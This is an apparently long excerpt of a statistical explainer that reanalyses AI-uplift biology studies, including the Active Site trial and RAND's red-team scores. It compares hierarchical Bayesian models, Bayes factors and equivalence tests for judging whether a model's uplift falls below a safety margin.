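Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why its team did not rely on the primary outcome alone. The chance of completing all three core tasks is roughly the product of the chances of completing each one, so it is very small, and one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Success on a single task is a less direct measure of the ability to complete the whole sequence, but more people succeeded at single tasks, so comparing those results can reveal smaller differences.

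The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a hierarchical model, which estimates an effect for each task and a typical effect across tasks at the same time. For participant i and task j, a model of this kind can be written as follows:

- Success on the task has probability p(i, j).
- log[p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j))] = a(j) + b(j) × AI(i) + s(i)
- a(j) ~ Normal(A, σa)
- b(j) ~ Normal(B, σb)
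- s(i) ~ Normal(0, σs)

The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of success, which, unlike a probability, isn't limited to values between 0 and 1. The term a(j) represents how easy task j is. AI(i) is 1 for people with AI and 0 for everyone else, so b(j) is the effect of AI on that task. The term s(i) represents participant i's general skill, which matters because the same people attempted all five tasks. A model that ignored skill would treat one able person's five successes as five independent pieces of evidence.

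The line for b(j) produces partial pooling by assuming that the effects on different tasks resemble each other. The model therefore moves each task's estimate toward the typical effect B, and moves the noisiest estimates most. For assembling DNA, the observed odds ratio is 0.82, slightly unfavorable to AI. Suppose that true effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation (σb) of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, so that most tasks' odds ratios are within a factor of about 1.8 of the typical one. A simplified calculation from the published counts, which leaves out participants' skill, then moves the estimate for assembling DNA to about 1.17. The estimate rises because results on the other four tasks all favored AI, so under this model the one unfavorable result is mostly due to chance.

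The model's estimate for a typical task is a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at all. The interval's upper end matches the primary outcome's by coincidence. The researchers call the likely uplift modest and say the interval excludes effects greater than 2.6-fold.

The published interval is enough to estimate the probability of exceeding other margins, if the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normal:

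1. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.301 and 0.963.
2. Their midpoint is 0.331, which corresponds to a median ratio of 1.39.
3. A 95 percent interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 1.264/3.92 = 0.323.
4. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, which is 0.23 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the probability of a ratio above 1.5 is about 41 percent.
5. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the probability of a ratio above 2 is about 13 percent.

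The same approximation gives an 85 percent probability that the ratio is above 1, which agrees with the published figure. The word "modest" fits the best estimate better than the full range of effects the data allow, because a doubling on a typical task still has about a 1 in 8 chance.

Active Site's summary gives a different range for the average novice, 0.69 to 2.4 times. Both ranges may come from the same posterior. Under the approximation above, the highest-density interval for the ratio is about 0.65 to 2.44, close to the summary's range. The highest-density interval for the ratio's logarithm, converted back to a ratio, is 0.74 to 2.62. With a margin of 2.5, an analyst using Kruschke's rule would then call the uplift negligible on the ratio scale but reach no decision on the log scale, which is the inconsistency that Etz and colleagues describe. The probability of a ratio above 2.5 is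 about 3.5 percent on either scale.

### Progress through the steps

The researchers also divided each task into steps and recorded how far every participant got. For each of the four tasks after the warm-up, they fitted a model in which AI multiplies the odds of completing each step by the same factor. The posterior probability that AI raised these odds ranged from 81 to 96 percent across the tasks. This analysis uses information that the other results leave out, since the success rates count someone who completes four of five steps as a failure.

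Active Site reports that the AI group did better at 16 of the 17 steps. This count has the same weakness as Marcus's coin tosses. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a group that leads early will tend to stay ahead. The posterior probabilities are better evidence because they count each participant's furthest step only once per task, although the same participants did all four tasks.

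A group can also complete more steps without completing the task more often. The AI group led at every step of DNA assembly except the last, which 12 of its members completed, compared with 14 in the internet-only group. A model that assumes the same benefit at every step cannot represent an advantage that disappears at the last one.

A later reanalysis casts doubt on how one of those steps was scored. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans compared the scores with participants' laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for assembling DNA. Many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong options, then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using an approach that could have worked.

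The trial's scoring therefore overstated how far many people in the AI group had got. This affects the comparison between the groups only if the internet-only group made this kind of mistake more or less often than the AI group. For example, if people with AI were more likely to request a long list of materials, the scoring would have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Final success rates do not have this problem because the researchers tested the finished DNA. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 12 succeeded.

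### How far to trust the pooled estimate

The researchers describe the model as post hoc, meaning they chose it after seeing the data. Using a Bayesian analysis doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a model because they like its answer. However, they fitted four versions, with and without participants' skill and with and without pooling across tasks, and published all four results, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. The pooled estimate also makes AI look more helpful than the registered outcome does, so there is little reason to suspect that this choice of model gives false reassurance.

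They selected the final model by how well each candidate predicted results left out of the fitting. Including participants' skill improved the prediction score from −362.7 to −309.0 (higher is better), while pooling across tasks improved it only from −310.8 to −309.0. The data thus strongly support the claim that some participants were generally more capable than others, but give little reason to prefer partial pooling to estimating each task separately. The main reason to pool is the judgment that AI is likely to help by similar amounts on related laboratory tasks.

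Five tasks are too few to measure how much the effect varies between tasks, so the result depends on what the analyst assumes about σb. In the simplified calculation, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a 95 percent interval for the typical odds ratio of about 0.95 to 2.05, while a standard deviation of 1 gives about 0.53 to 3.6. The estimated odds ratio for assembling DNA is 1.36 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. The observed odds ratios differ between tasks no more than expected by chance, which is consistent with a small σb but does not establish one.

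The estimated risk ratio also depends on how hard the "typical task" is. Across all five tasks, the AI group had 150 successes in 385 cases and the internet-only group had 129 in 380, a risk ratio of 1.15. The geometric mean of the five risk ratios is 1.22. The published estimate of 1.42 is higher than either, probably because the model works with odds. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a success rate of 5 percent to 7.3 percent, a risk ratio of 1.46, but it raises 80 percent to 85.7 percent, a risk ratio of 1.07. The estimate of 1.42 is therefore not an average of the gains that the trial observed.

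The tasks were also linked in ways that the model does not fully capture. Participants chose which tasks to work on, the researchers released some tasks later than others, and people had to make progress in cell culture before trying to produce the virus. An advantage in cell culture could therefore let more people in the AI group attempt virus production, and the model would count part of that advantage twice. The researchers acknowledge that, because of these features, they cannot cleanly estimate AI's effect on any single task.

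These links also make it hard to convert a typical-task ratio into one for the whole sequence. If AI multiplied the success rate on each of the three core tasks by 1.42 and the tasks were independent, it would multiply the rate for completing all three by about 2.9. But if the tasks were independent, only about one person in the internet-only group would probably have completed all three, and five did. Success was concentrated among a few capable people, so cubing the ratio probably overstates the gain.

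The remaining assumption is the prior for the effect of AI. The researchers used weakly informative priors, which only gently discourage extreme values, and published their code, so others can rerun the model with different priors. A rough alternative is to treat the published interval as a summary of the data alone and combine it with each of two stronger priors. A skeptic might expect no effect and be 95 percent sure that the ratio for a typical task lies between 0.5 and 2. An analyst impressed by AI models' scores on biology tests might expect a doubling and be 95 percent sure that the ratio lies between 1 and 4.

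| Prior | Median ratio after the trial | 95 percent credible interval | Probability above 1.5 | Probability above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly informative (as published) | 1.4 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 41 percent | 13 percent |
| Skeptical | 1.2 | 0.75 to 1.91 | 17 percent | 2 percent |
| Expecting a doubling | 1.6 | 1.03 to 2.62 | 65 percent | 20 percent |

The trial moved both analysts' estimates toward a ratio of about 1.4, but they still disagree. If the margin is a ratio of 1.5, the skeptic would probably call the uplift negligible and the other analyst probably would not. They would agree that much larger effects are unlikely, since under all three priors the probability that AI tripled the success rate on a typical task is below 1 percent.

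## Weighing no uplift against some uplift with Bayes factors

The skeptic and the analyst who expected a doubling both started from a continuous prior, which gives zero probability to an uplift of exactly zero, so no amount of data could have led either of them to conclude that AI made no difference. A Bayes factor compares that hypothesis directly with the alternative that AI made some difference. If the factor, written BF01, is 4, the data are four times as probable under "no uplift" as under "some uplift". If it is 0.25, the data are four times as probable under "some uplift".

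### Average likelihoods and posterior odds

"No uplift" makes a definite prediction about the data, but "some uplift" needs a prior distribution over possible uplifts before it predicts anything. The Bayes factor for no uplift is the likelihood of the data at zero uplift divided by the likelihood averaged over that prior. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) traces the method to a 1935 paper by Harold Jeffreys, who wanted to compare the predictions of two competing theories.

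The average has a simple form if the estimate is roughly normal and the alternative is a normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation τ. With z as the observed uplift divided by its standard error (SE):

BF01 = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp[−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²)]

Suppose τ is 5 points, as in the analyst's prior for the three invented studies. BF01 is 1.1 for the study with 16 participants, 1.2 for the one with 100 and 4.5 for the one with 1,600. Only the largest study provides much evidence that the model made no difference.

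A shortcut called the Savage-Dickey method gives the same Bayes factor by dividing the posterior density at zero uplift by the prior density there. In the study with 100 participants, the analyst's prior had a density of 0.080 at zero and the posterior had 0.094. The ratio is 1.2, so the data made zero uplift slightly more plausible.

To use a Bayes factor, a reader multiplies it by the prior odds:

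posterior odds of no uplift = BF01 × prior odds of no uplift

A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely has prior odds of 1 to 1. After the largest study, the odds are 4.5 to 1 in favor of no uplift, a probability of 82 percent. A reader who gave "no uplift" only a 10 percent chance has prior odds of 1 to 9, which rise to about 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Both readers can use the same Bayes factor, so it is worth reporting separately from anyone's prior odds.

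People can easily mistake the Bayes factor for the posterior odds. Wong et al. (2022) describe a common argument for Bayesian statistics: researchers want the probability of a hypothesis given the data. To get that probability from a Bayes factor, they must combine it with prior odds.

### Verbal scales

Jeffreys proposed a scale that labels ranges of the Bayes factor, and Kass and Raftery modified it. Both scales describe evidence against the null hypothesis, but the labels apply equally to evidence for it.

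| Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2: not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3: not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10: substantial | 3 to 20: positive |
| 10 to 100: strong | 20 to 150: strong |
| Above 100: decisive | Above 150: very strong |

The boundaries between categories are conventions. Jeffreys spaced his at half-powers of ten, and Kass and Raftery chose theirs partly by rounding. A Bayes factor of 15 is therefore "strong" evidence on Jeffreys's scale but only "positive" on Kass and Raftery's. Kass and Raftery also mention an argument that forensic evidence should reach odds of 1,000 to 1 before it can settle a criminal trial on its own. A decision about releasing a model with possible pandemic consequences might also reasonably require more than "substantial" evidence.

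On these scales, a null result can count as strong evidence of no effect if the study is large enough. Kass and Raftery reanalyzed data on 441 Irish students to test whether gender affected completion of secondary education. The Bayes factor was above 20 in favor of no effect, whereas an ordinary test would have shown only that the effect was "not significant".

### The default Bayes factor for RAND's teams

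Psychologists often use a default alternative hypothesis that requires no knowledge of the subject. It expresses the effect in standard deviations and assigns it a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. With the usual scale of 0.707, half of the probability lies within 0.707 standard deviations of zero. RAND's viability scores had a pooled standard deviation of 0.89 points, so this alternative assigns a 50% probability to an effect within 0.63 points of zero.

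The calculation from the 12 published scores has four steps:

1. An ordinary t-test, which assumes that both groups vary equally, gives t = −0.41 with 10 degrees of freedom.
2. The effective sample size for comparing eight teams with four is (8 × 4)/(8 + 4) = 2.67.
3. For each possible effect δ, the probability density of t = −0.41 comes from a t distribution shifted by δ × √2.67.
4. Averaging those densities over the Cauchy distribution and dividing the average into the density at δ = 0 gives BF01 = 2.0.

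That alternative includes the possibility that the models made plans worse. Restricting it to positive uplift raises BF01 to 2.6, because the observed difference was slightly negative. The t-value of −0.49 that Mouton and colleagues published, which does not assume equal variances, gives almost the same results.

A reader who began at even odds would become 67 percent confident of no uplift with the first alternative and 72 percent confident with the second. A reader who began 80 percent confident that the models helped would still be about 61 percent confident of that, even with the larger Bayes factor. This evidence is worth no more than a bare mention on both verbal scales.

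The study could hardly have produced stronger evidence for no uplift. Even an exact tie between the two groups would have given a BF01 of only 2.1, because twelve teams are too few to distinguish zero uplift from the many small and moderate uplifts that are plausible under the alternative. For LLM A alone, BF01 against positive uplift is 1.7.

The scale of 0.707 is also a convention. Halving it lowers BF01 against positive uplift from 2.6 to 1.8. Doubling it raises BF01 to 4.3, which would move the evidence from "bare mention" to "substantial" with no change in any team's score.

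### Active Site's counts

For the Active Site trial, it is more natural to define the alternative as a risk ratio. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 4 of 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. The logarithm of a risk ratio is roughly normal, so the calculation can use the same approach as before:

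1. The risk ratio is 0.79, and its logarithm is −0.236.
2. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.651.
3. The alternative is the positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero, with a scale of ln 2 = 0.693. It gives a 68 percent probability to ratios between 1 and 2, and 32 percent to larger ones.
4. The likelihood of the observed result is 0.574 if there is no uplift and averages 0.322 under the alternative, so BF01 = 1.8.

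With a scale of ln 5, which puts 68 percent of the probability on ratios between 1 and 5, BF01 is 3.4. A reader who starts at even odds would end with a 64 percent probability of no uplift in the first case and 77 percent in the second. The trial had 153 participants, but only nine successes contribute to this comparison. They provide about as much evidence as RAND's 12 teams.

The result also depends on the choice of outcome. Hong and colleagues used their hierarchical model to estimate a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If we treat that interval as a summary of the data, BF01 is about 1.2 with a scale of ln 2 and 2.5 with a scale of ln 5. The pooled data therefore support "no uplift" less than the registered outcome does.

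In both studies' main results, the observed uplift was slightly below zero, so zero fits the data better than any positive value does. Every alternative that allows only positive uplift therefore gives a BF01 above 1, whatever its scale. The choice of alternative affects only how far above 1 the BF01 is.

### Why a vague alternative makes the null look better

BF01 for the Active Site trial keeps rising as the alternative spreads out:

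| Scale of the alternative, as a risk ratio | BF01 against positive uplift |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 |

The last row counts as strong evidence for no uplift on both scales, but it adds no new information about the trial. The average likelihood falls because the alternative puts more and more of its probability on uplifts that would make the data almost impossible. Since 6.6 percent of the internet-only group succeeded, the ratio would have been only about 15 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. An alternative that gives substantial probability to ratios in the thousands is a poor description of "some uplift", so a Bayes factor that favors the null over it is little reason to believe there was no uplift.

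This is one form of the Jeffreys-Lindley effect. Kass and Raftery call it Bartlett's paradox and warn that a very wide prior, meant to be noninformative, forces the Bayes factor to favor the null. A wide prior has little influence on an estimate, but its width still affects a Bayes factor as the sample grows, because the width is part of the hypothesis being tested.

A wide prior under the alternative can even turn a significant result into evidence for no effect. Suppose the invented study with 1,600 participants had observed an uplift of 2 points with a standard error of 1 (p = 0.046). If the alternative's prior has a standard deviation of 5 points, BF01 is 0.75, so the data slightly favor some effect. If the standard deviation is 50 points, BF01 is 6.8, because an uplift of 2 points is unlikely under no effect but even less likely under an alternative that puts most of its probability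 on effects of tens of points.

The result for Active Site's cell culture task (p = 0.06) also depends on the scale. Against positive uplift with a scale of ln 2, BF01 is 0.7, which slightly favors uplift. With ln 5, it is 1.5, which slightly favors no uplift. The wider alternative is clearly unsuitable here. Because 55 percent of the internet-only group succeeded, no ratio above 1.8 was possible, yet that alternative puts about 70 percent of its probability above 1.8. Even the scale of ln 2 puts about 40 percent there. With a more realistic scale of ln 1.5, the data favor uplift by about 2 to 1. A scale that seems reasonable for one task can be unsuitable for another with a different base rate.

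### Alternatives from forecasts

A better way to choose the alternative is to ask what people who expect uplift predict. If they predict a typical effect size, an analyst can use it as the scale of a half-normal distribution, which treats smaller effects as more plausible than larger ones. If theory or the measuring scale sets a maximum effect, a uniform distribution from zero to that maximum may be suitable. The prediction must come from a source other than the result being tested, because basing the alternative on the observed effect would use the same data twice.

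The survey by Parry and colleagues supplies suitable predictions for Active Site's trial. Its median forecasts were 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. Taken literally, these give two precise hypotheses: the AI group's success rate is 12 percent if AI makes no difference, or 27 percent if AI helps as much as forecast. Both hypotheses predict 12 percent for the internet-only group, so that group's results cancel out of the Bayes factor.

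The likelihood of 4 successes among 77 people is proportional to p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³, where p is the success rate. Dividing the likelihood at 12 percent by the likelihood at 27 percent gives a BF01 of about 33,000, which any scale for interpreting Bayes factors would class as overwhelming evidence for no uplift.

Most of that evidence is about how hard the tasks were. The AI group's rate was 5.2 percent, below both predictions, and a Bayes factor measures only how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other, even if both predicted it badly. If we keep the forecast ratio of 2.25 but apply it to the internet-only group's actual rate of 6.6 percent, the alternative becomes 14.8 percent, and BF01 falls from 33,000 to 33.

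The forecasts of different groups make the problem easier to see:

| Forecasters | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Ratio | BF01, forecast base rate | BF01, actual base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12 percent | 27 percent | 2.25 | 33,000 | 33 |
| Superforecasters | 8 percent | 16 percent | 2 | 48 | 13 |
| Virologists | 30 percent | 40 percent | 1.33 | 24,000 | 1.8 |

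Virologists predicted the smallest ratio, which should be the hardest to distinguish from no uplift. But their forecast gives a Bayes factor of 24,000 because they greatly overestimated how many people would succeed under any conditions. Correcting the base rate removes almost all of this evidence.

Even the corrected figures are too high, because they treat 6.6 percent as the exact base rate. That rate comes from 5 successes among 76 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 percent. If it were 3.5 percent, a 2.25-fold uplift would put the AI group at about 8 percent, and 4 successes among 77 people would not be surprising.

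To allow for this uncertainty, an analyst can average over possible base rates. Suppose every base rate from 0 to 44 percent is equally plausible under both hypotheses. (Above 44 percent, a 2.25-fold increase would exceed 100 percent.) The calculation now uses both groups' counts, and BF01 is about 5.6. The prior for the base rate still matters, because a uniform prior gives little probability to rates as low as 3 percent, and the uplift hypothesis fits the data only at such low rates. A prior that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, so that a rate between 1 and 2 percent is as plausible as one between 10 and 20 percent, lowers BF01 to 3.4.

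All these versions also assume that believers in uplift expect a ratio of exactly 2.25, though few would be so specific. A half-normal alternative with a scale of ln 2.25, which allows smaller and larger effects, gives a BF01 of 2.0. The same nine successes therefore give Bayes factors from 2 to 33,000. The lower figures better answer whether AI multiplied the success rate, because they do not count the forecasters' mistakes about task difficulty as evidence for the null hypothesis.

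The forecasts fit the data much worse if they are read as predicting a difference rather than a ratio. A gain of 15 percentage points from a base of 6.6 percent would have brought the AI group to 21.6 percent. BF01 against that alternative is about 3,000 if the base rate is known, and about 1,000 if every possible base rate is equally plausible. Active Site's data are very strong evidence against a gain of 15 points but weak evidence against a ratio of 2.25. This agrees with the bounds on the two scales.

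### Testing whether uplift is below the margin

A regulator rarely needs to know whether uplift is exactly zero. Morey and Rouder (2011), in *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, developed Bayes factors in which the null hypothesis covers a range of negligible effects. They were concerned that, with enough data, researchers would reject a useful and nearly true hypothesis because of trivial deviations from zero.

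For a safety claim, the two hypotheses can be "uplift is below the margin", including any negative effect, and "uplift is at or above the margin". *Testing via model comparison*, a textbook chapter, describes the usual approach, which places both hypotheses inside one larger model. The analyst chooses a single prior for all possible uplifts, updates it with the data and compares the odds before and after:

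Bayes factor for "below" = (posterior odds of being below the margin) / (prior odds of being below it)

Suppose the margin for Active Site's primary outcome is a doubling, and the logarithm of the ratio has a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ln 2. The probability of a ratio of 2 or more falls from 15.9 percent in the prior to 4.2 percent in the posterior. The odds that the ratio is below the margin rise from 5.3 to 22.7, so the Bayes factor is 4.3.

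This Bayes factor is also less sensitive to the width of the prior. It is 6.8 if the standard deviation is ln 5 and 9.6 if it is ln 100, and it never exceeds about 12, however wide the prior. A wider prior adds improbable values on both sides of the margin, so the null hypothesis no longer gains an unlimited advantage. This limit exists only because negative effects count as below the margin. If the null hypothesis covered only ratios between 1 and 2, the Bayes factor in its favor would again grow without limit as the prior widened.

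RAND's data are stronger evidence that uplift is below a margin than that it is zero. With the default Cauchy prior, the Bayes factor is roughly 30 for an uplift below 1 point and 6 for an uplift below half a point, but only 2.6 for zero uplift against positive uplift. This is because 12 teams are too few to distinguish zero from an uplift of 0.2 points, but enough to distinguish small uplifts from those above 1 point. For LLM A alone, the Bayes factor for an uplift below 1 point is only about 6.

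The Bayes factor of 30 is somewhat too high because the default prior includes impossible uplifts. RAND's scale stops at 9 and the internet-only teams averaged 3.5, so the average uplift could not exceed 5.5 points. About a fifth of the probability that the default prior gives to uplifts above 1 point falls above that limit. Excluding those values lowers the Bayes factor to about 23.

Interval tests of this kind resemble equivalence tests but can support either hypothesis. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (2019) criticizes the conventional approach because it can provide evidence only against its default hypothesis. If a study fails an equivalence test, the p-value cannot distinguish strong evidence of a large uplift from a lack of evidence. A Bayes factor can, since it would be far below 1 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

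The calculations do not require special programming. According to *Using the ‘BayesFactor’ package, version 0.9.2+*, a manual for free statistical software, a user can specify an interval and receive two Bayes factors. The first compares values inside the interval with exactly zero, and the second compares values outside it with exactly zero. Dividing the first by the second gives the Bayes factor for values inside the interval against values outside it.

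### Objections to Bayes factors

Many statisticians find it strange to test whether an effect is exactly zero. Access to a language model almost certainly changes people's performance at least slightly, for better or worse, so the null hypothesis is almost certainly false before anyone collects data. Kass and Raftery reply that scientists routinely accept theories they know to be approximate. They quote Jeffreys's remark that a modern significance test would have rejected the law of gravitation at every point in its history.

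That defense is less convincing for uplift. A simple physical law is worth keeping despite small errors because it predicts new situations well. Nobody hopes to apply "GPT-4 has no effect on attack planning" to new situations, and its only practical use is as a stand-in for "the effect is too small to matter".

How well an exact null approximates an interval null depends on the study's precision. Kass and Raftery cite a result that the approximation is good if the interval extends less than about half a standard error on either side of no effect. In the Active Site trial, that range covers ratios from about 0.85 to 1.18. The exact null therefore introduces little error for someone who regards only an uplift below 18 percent as negligible, but someone who regards anything short of a doubling as negligible needs the interval version, as most regulators probably would.

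Opponents also argue that Bayes factors depend too much on the prior. Kass and Raftery concede that a Bayes factor tends to be more sensitive to the prior than the posterior probability of an interval is. A Replication Index post about default Bayesian tests gives an example in which the most likely effect is 0.165 standard deviations. The 95 percent credible interval (0.055 to 0.275) excludes zero, but the Bayes factor is 1, which favors neither hypothesis. The post presents this as a contradiction between two Bayesian methods.

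Both results can be correct. The interval shows which effects are plausible if there is some effect, while the Bayes factor compares zero with everything the alternative predicted, including large effects that the data exclude. But a reader who saw only the Bayes factor would miss the most useful finding, that the effect is probably small and positive, so anyone who reports a Bayes factor for uplift should give the interval too.

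Researchers usually address the problem of priors with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the Bayes factor under a range of reasonable priors. They often plot the Bayes factor against the scale of the prior under the alternative hypothesis. In one of Kass and Raftery's examples, an experiment on why people make errors in database searches, the original Bayes factor was 8. The analysts shifted, halved and doubled their priors in about ten million combinations and discarded the unreasonable ones. The lowest remaining Bayes factor was 3, so they reported "some evidence, though not strong evidence".

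The Bayes factors for the two uplift studies are fairly stable across different scales, provided implausibly wide alternatives are excluded. For RAND, BF01 against positive uplift is between about 1.8 and 4.3 as the scale varies from half to twice the default. For Active Site, it is between 1.4 and 4.8 as the scale varies from a ratio of 1.5 to 10. None of these values is strong enough evidence to persuade someone with a good reason to expect uplift that there is none.

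Even with a sensitivity analysis, a developer can emphasize whichever alternative makes its model look safest. It could truthfully report that Active Site's data favor "no uplift" by 33,000 to 1, and many readers would not think to check the assumed base rate. The remedy is to register the alternative, the prior for the base rate, and the range of scales for the sensitivity analysis before the study. Independent forecasts are a good source for the alternative because the forecasters do not profit from a null result. Their predictions still need to be converted into an alternative, and the registered plan should specify whether they represent a ratio or a difference.

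Registration cannot make a study informative if the two hypotheses predict nearly the same data. After Parry and colleagues' respondents learned the trial's results, their median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat with newer models. If 6.6 percent of people again succeed without AI, that forecast implies almost no uplift, and a repeat with 153 participants would produce a Bayes factor close to 1 whichever hypothesis was true.

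## Choosing among the methods and planning a study large enough

Analyses of RAND's 12 scores give three results that can look inconsistent. The difference between the groups is not significant, the data exclude an uplift of 1 point, but they barely favor zero uplift over some uplift.

| Method | Result for RAND's data | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | p = 0.64 | How often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large |
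| Equivalence test, margin of 1 point | p = 0.01, upper bound 0.61 points | How often an estimate this low would occur if the uplift were 1 point |
| Bayesian estimate, flat prior | 7 percent chance of uplift above half a point | How probable a given uplift is, for someone with that prior |
| Bayes factor, zero against the default alternative | BF01 = 2.0 | How much better zero predicted the data than a wide spread of effects did |

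The results do not conflict, because they all come from nearly the same estimate, −0.22 points with a standard error of about 0.46. If the estimate is roughly normal, it is about 31 times as likely under zero uplift as under an uplift of 1 point, so the equivalence test excludes 1 point. But it is only 2.2 times as likely under zero uplift as under an uplift of 0.4 points. The default alternative includes many effects that small, which keeps the Bayes factor close to 1. RAND's data therefore suggest that the average uplift was below 1 point but cannot show whether there was any.

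### Published comparisons of the methods

The choice of method can change the conclusion drawn from a whole set of null results. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated published experiments, including 15 whose original results counted as null. It treated a replication as successful if neither the original nor the repeat was statistically significant, and 11 of the 15 met that criterion. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed the same data with an equivalence test, using a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations. Only four of the 15 pairs passed that test in both the original and the repeat, and only one pair had a BF01 above 3 in both.

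The project counted two quite different pairs of studies among its 11 "successes" under its rule. In one pair, both studies were tiny, both estimates were large, and the Bayes factors slightly favored an effect. In the other, the samples were larger, the estimates were smaller, and the Bayes factors favored no effect (BF01 was 5 in the original and 4.1 in the repeat). Pawel and colleagues point out that under this rule, researchers can nearly always "replicate" a null result by making the second study small enough.

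The equivalence test and the Bayes factor disagreed about three effects from one experiment with unusually large samples (514 in the original and 1,153 in the replication). The data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with a negligible one. A very large uplift study could easily produce the same disagreement, and a regulator should then rely on the equivalence test.

A p-value is a poor guide to how strongly a null result supports the absence of an effect. Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence for no effect was strong on average, but its strength varied a lot, and sample size predicted that strength better than the p-value did.

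Simulations allow a more direct comparison because the researchers know the true effect. In *Preprint: Decisions About Equivalence*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared the two one-sided tests, Kruschke's rule with a 95 percent credible interval, and a Bayes factor for effects inside the margins against effects outside them. They varied the true effect from 0 to 0.5 standard deviations, the group size from 50 to 500, and the margin from 0.1 to 0.3. With small groups, the two one-sided tests and Kruschke's rule never led to a finding of equivalence. With 100 people per group, for example, a 90 percent interval extends about 0.23 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so it cannot fit inside margins of ±0.2. Both methods generally needed more than 250 people per group to be useful. The Bayes factor detected equivalence more often, and the researchers recommended it, especially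 for small samples.

The Bayes factor's advantage came from a more lenient standard. With a margin of 0.1 and a threshold as high as 10, it still produced false findings of equivalence more than 60 percent of the time in some of these simulations. To see why, suppose there are 100 people per group and the observed effect is exactly 0.1 standard deviations, right at the margin. The default prior gives only a 9 percent probability to effects within the margins. The data raise this to about 44 percent, so the Bayes factor in favor of equivalence is about 8, even though the effect is still more likely to lie outside the margins than inside.

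Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations with all the methods held to the same error rate. They generated 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of settings and adjusted the Bayesian rules until each wrongly declared equivalence 5 percent of the time when the true effect was at the margin. The methods then performed almost identically, except that the two one-sided tests did worse in small samples, a problem that a refined equivalence test fixed. The width of the prior no longer mattered. But the Bayes factor threshold required for a 5 percent error rate ranged from 4.0 to 196.2. With 100 people per group and a margin of 0.3, it was 58.1, far above the usual 3 or 10.

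Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, replied that this has little bearing on how people use the methods. They are right that few researchers would think of setting a threshold of 58.1, but for a safety claim that is a reason to distrust the usual thresholds until someone has checked how often they lead to false reassurance.

A third team, Göppert, Meyen and Franz, repeated the simulations in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes* and treated "undecided" as a separate outcome. They found that the Bayes factor was more often undecided when the groups truly differed than when they were equivalent. This biases it toward equivalence, and changing symmetrical thresholds does not remove the bias. In an uplift study, the bias would favor the conclusion that a model is safe.

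The one-sided comparison suited to uplift is less vulnerable because "below the margin" includes every negative effect and so starts with most of the prior probability. For example, a study might have 560 people per group and a 6 percent success rate without AI, and use the normal prior with a scale of ln 2 from the Active Site calculation. If the model doubled the success rate, requiring a Bayes factor of 10 would wrongly clear it only about 3 percent of the time.

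### Matching the method to the decision

Pawel and colleagues consider it a mistake to ask whether the equivalence test or the Bayes factor is better, because the two answer different questions. Much the same is true of all the methods here, so the choice usually depends on the purpose of the analysis.

The equivalence test is the best choice for certifying that uplift is below a limit. It limits the risk of clearing a dangerous model to a stated level and needs no prior, so a developer cannot improve its chances by choosing an optimistic prior. Regulators can also check the result from only the averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

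A Bayesian estimate is more useful for updating a risk estimate, because a risk model requires the probability of each possible uplift. It also lets decision-makers weigh how harmful each kind of error would be. Campbell and Gustafson give the rule that minimizes average loss. For uplift, the rule is to clear a model if the Bayes factor for "below the margin" exceeds k times the prior odds that uplift is above the margin, where k is how many times worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one.

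For Active Site's primary outcome, with the margin set at a doubling, the prior odds of being above the margin were about 0.19 and the Bayes factor was 4.3. The model passes if k is 20, which gives a threshold of 3.8, but fails if k is 100, which raises the threshold to 19. Many people would put k well above 100 when wrongly passing a model could contribute to a pandemic.

Bayes factors work best for comparing two theories stated in advance, such as one forecaster's prediction of a doubling and another's of no change.

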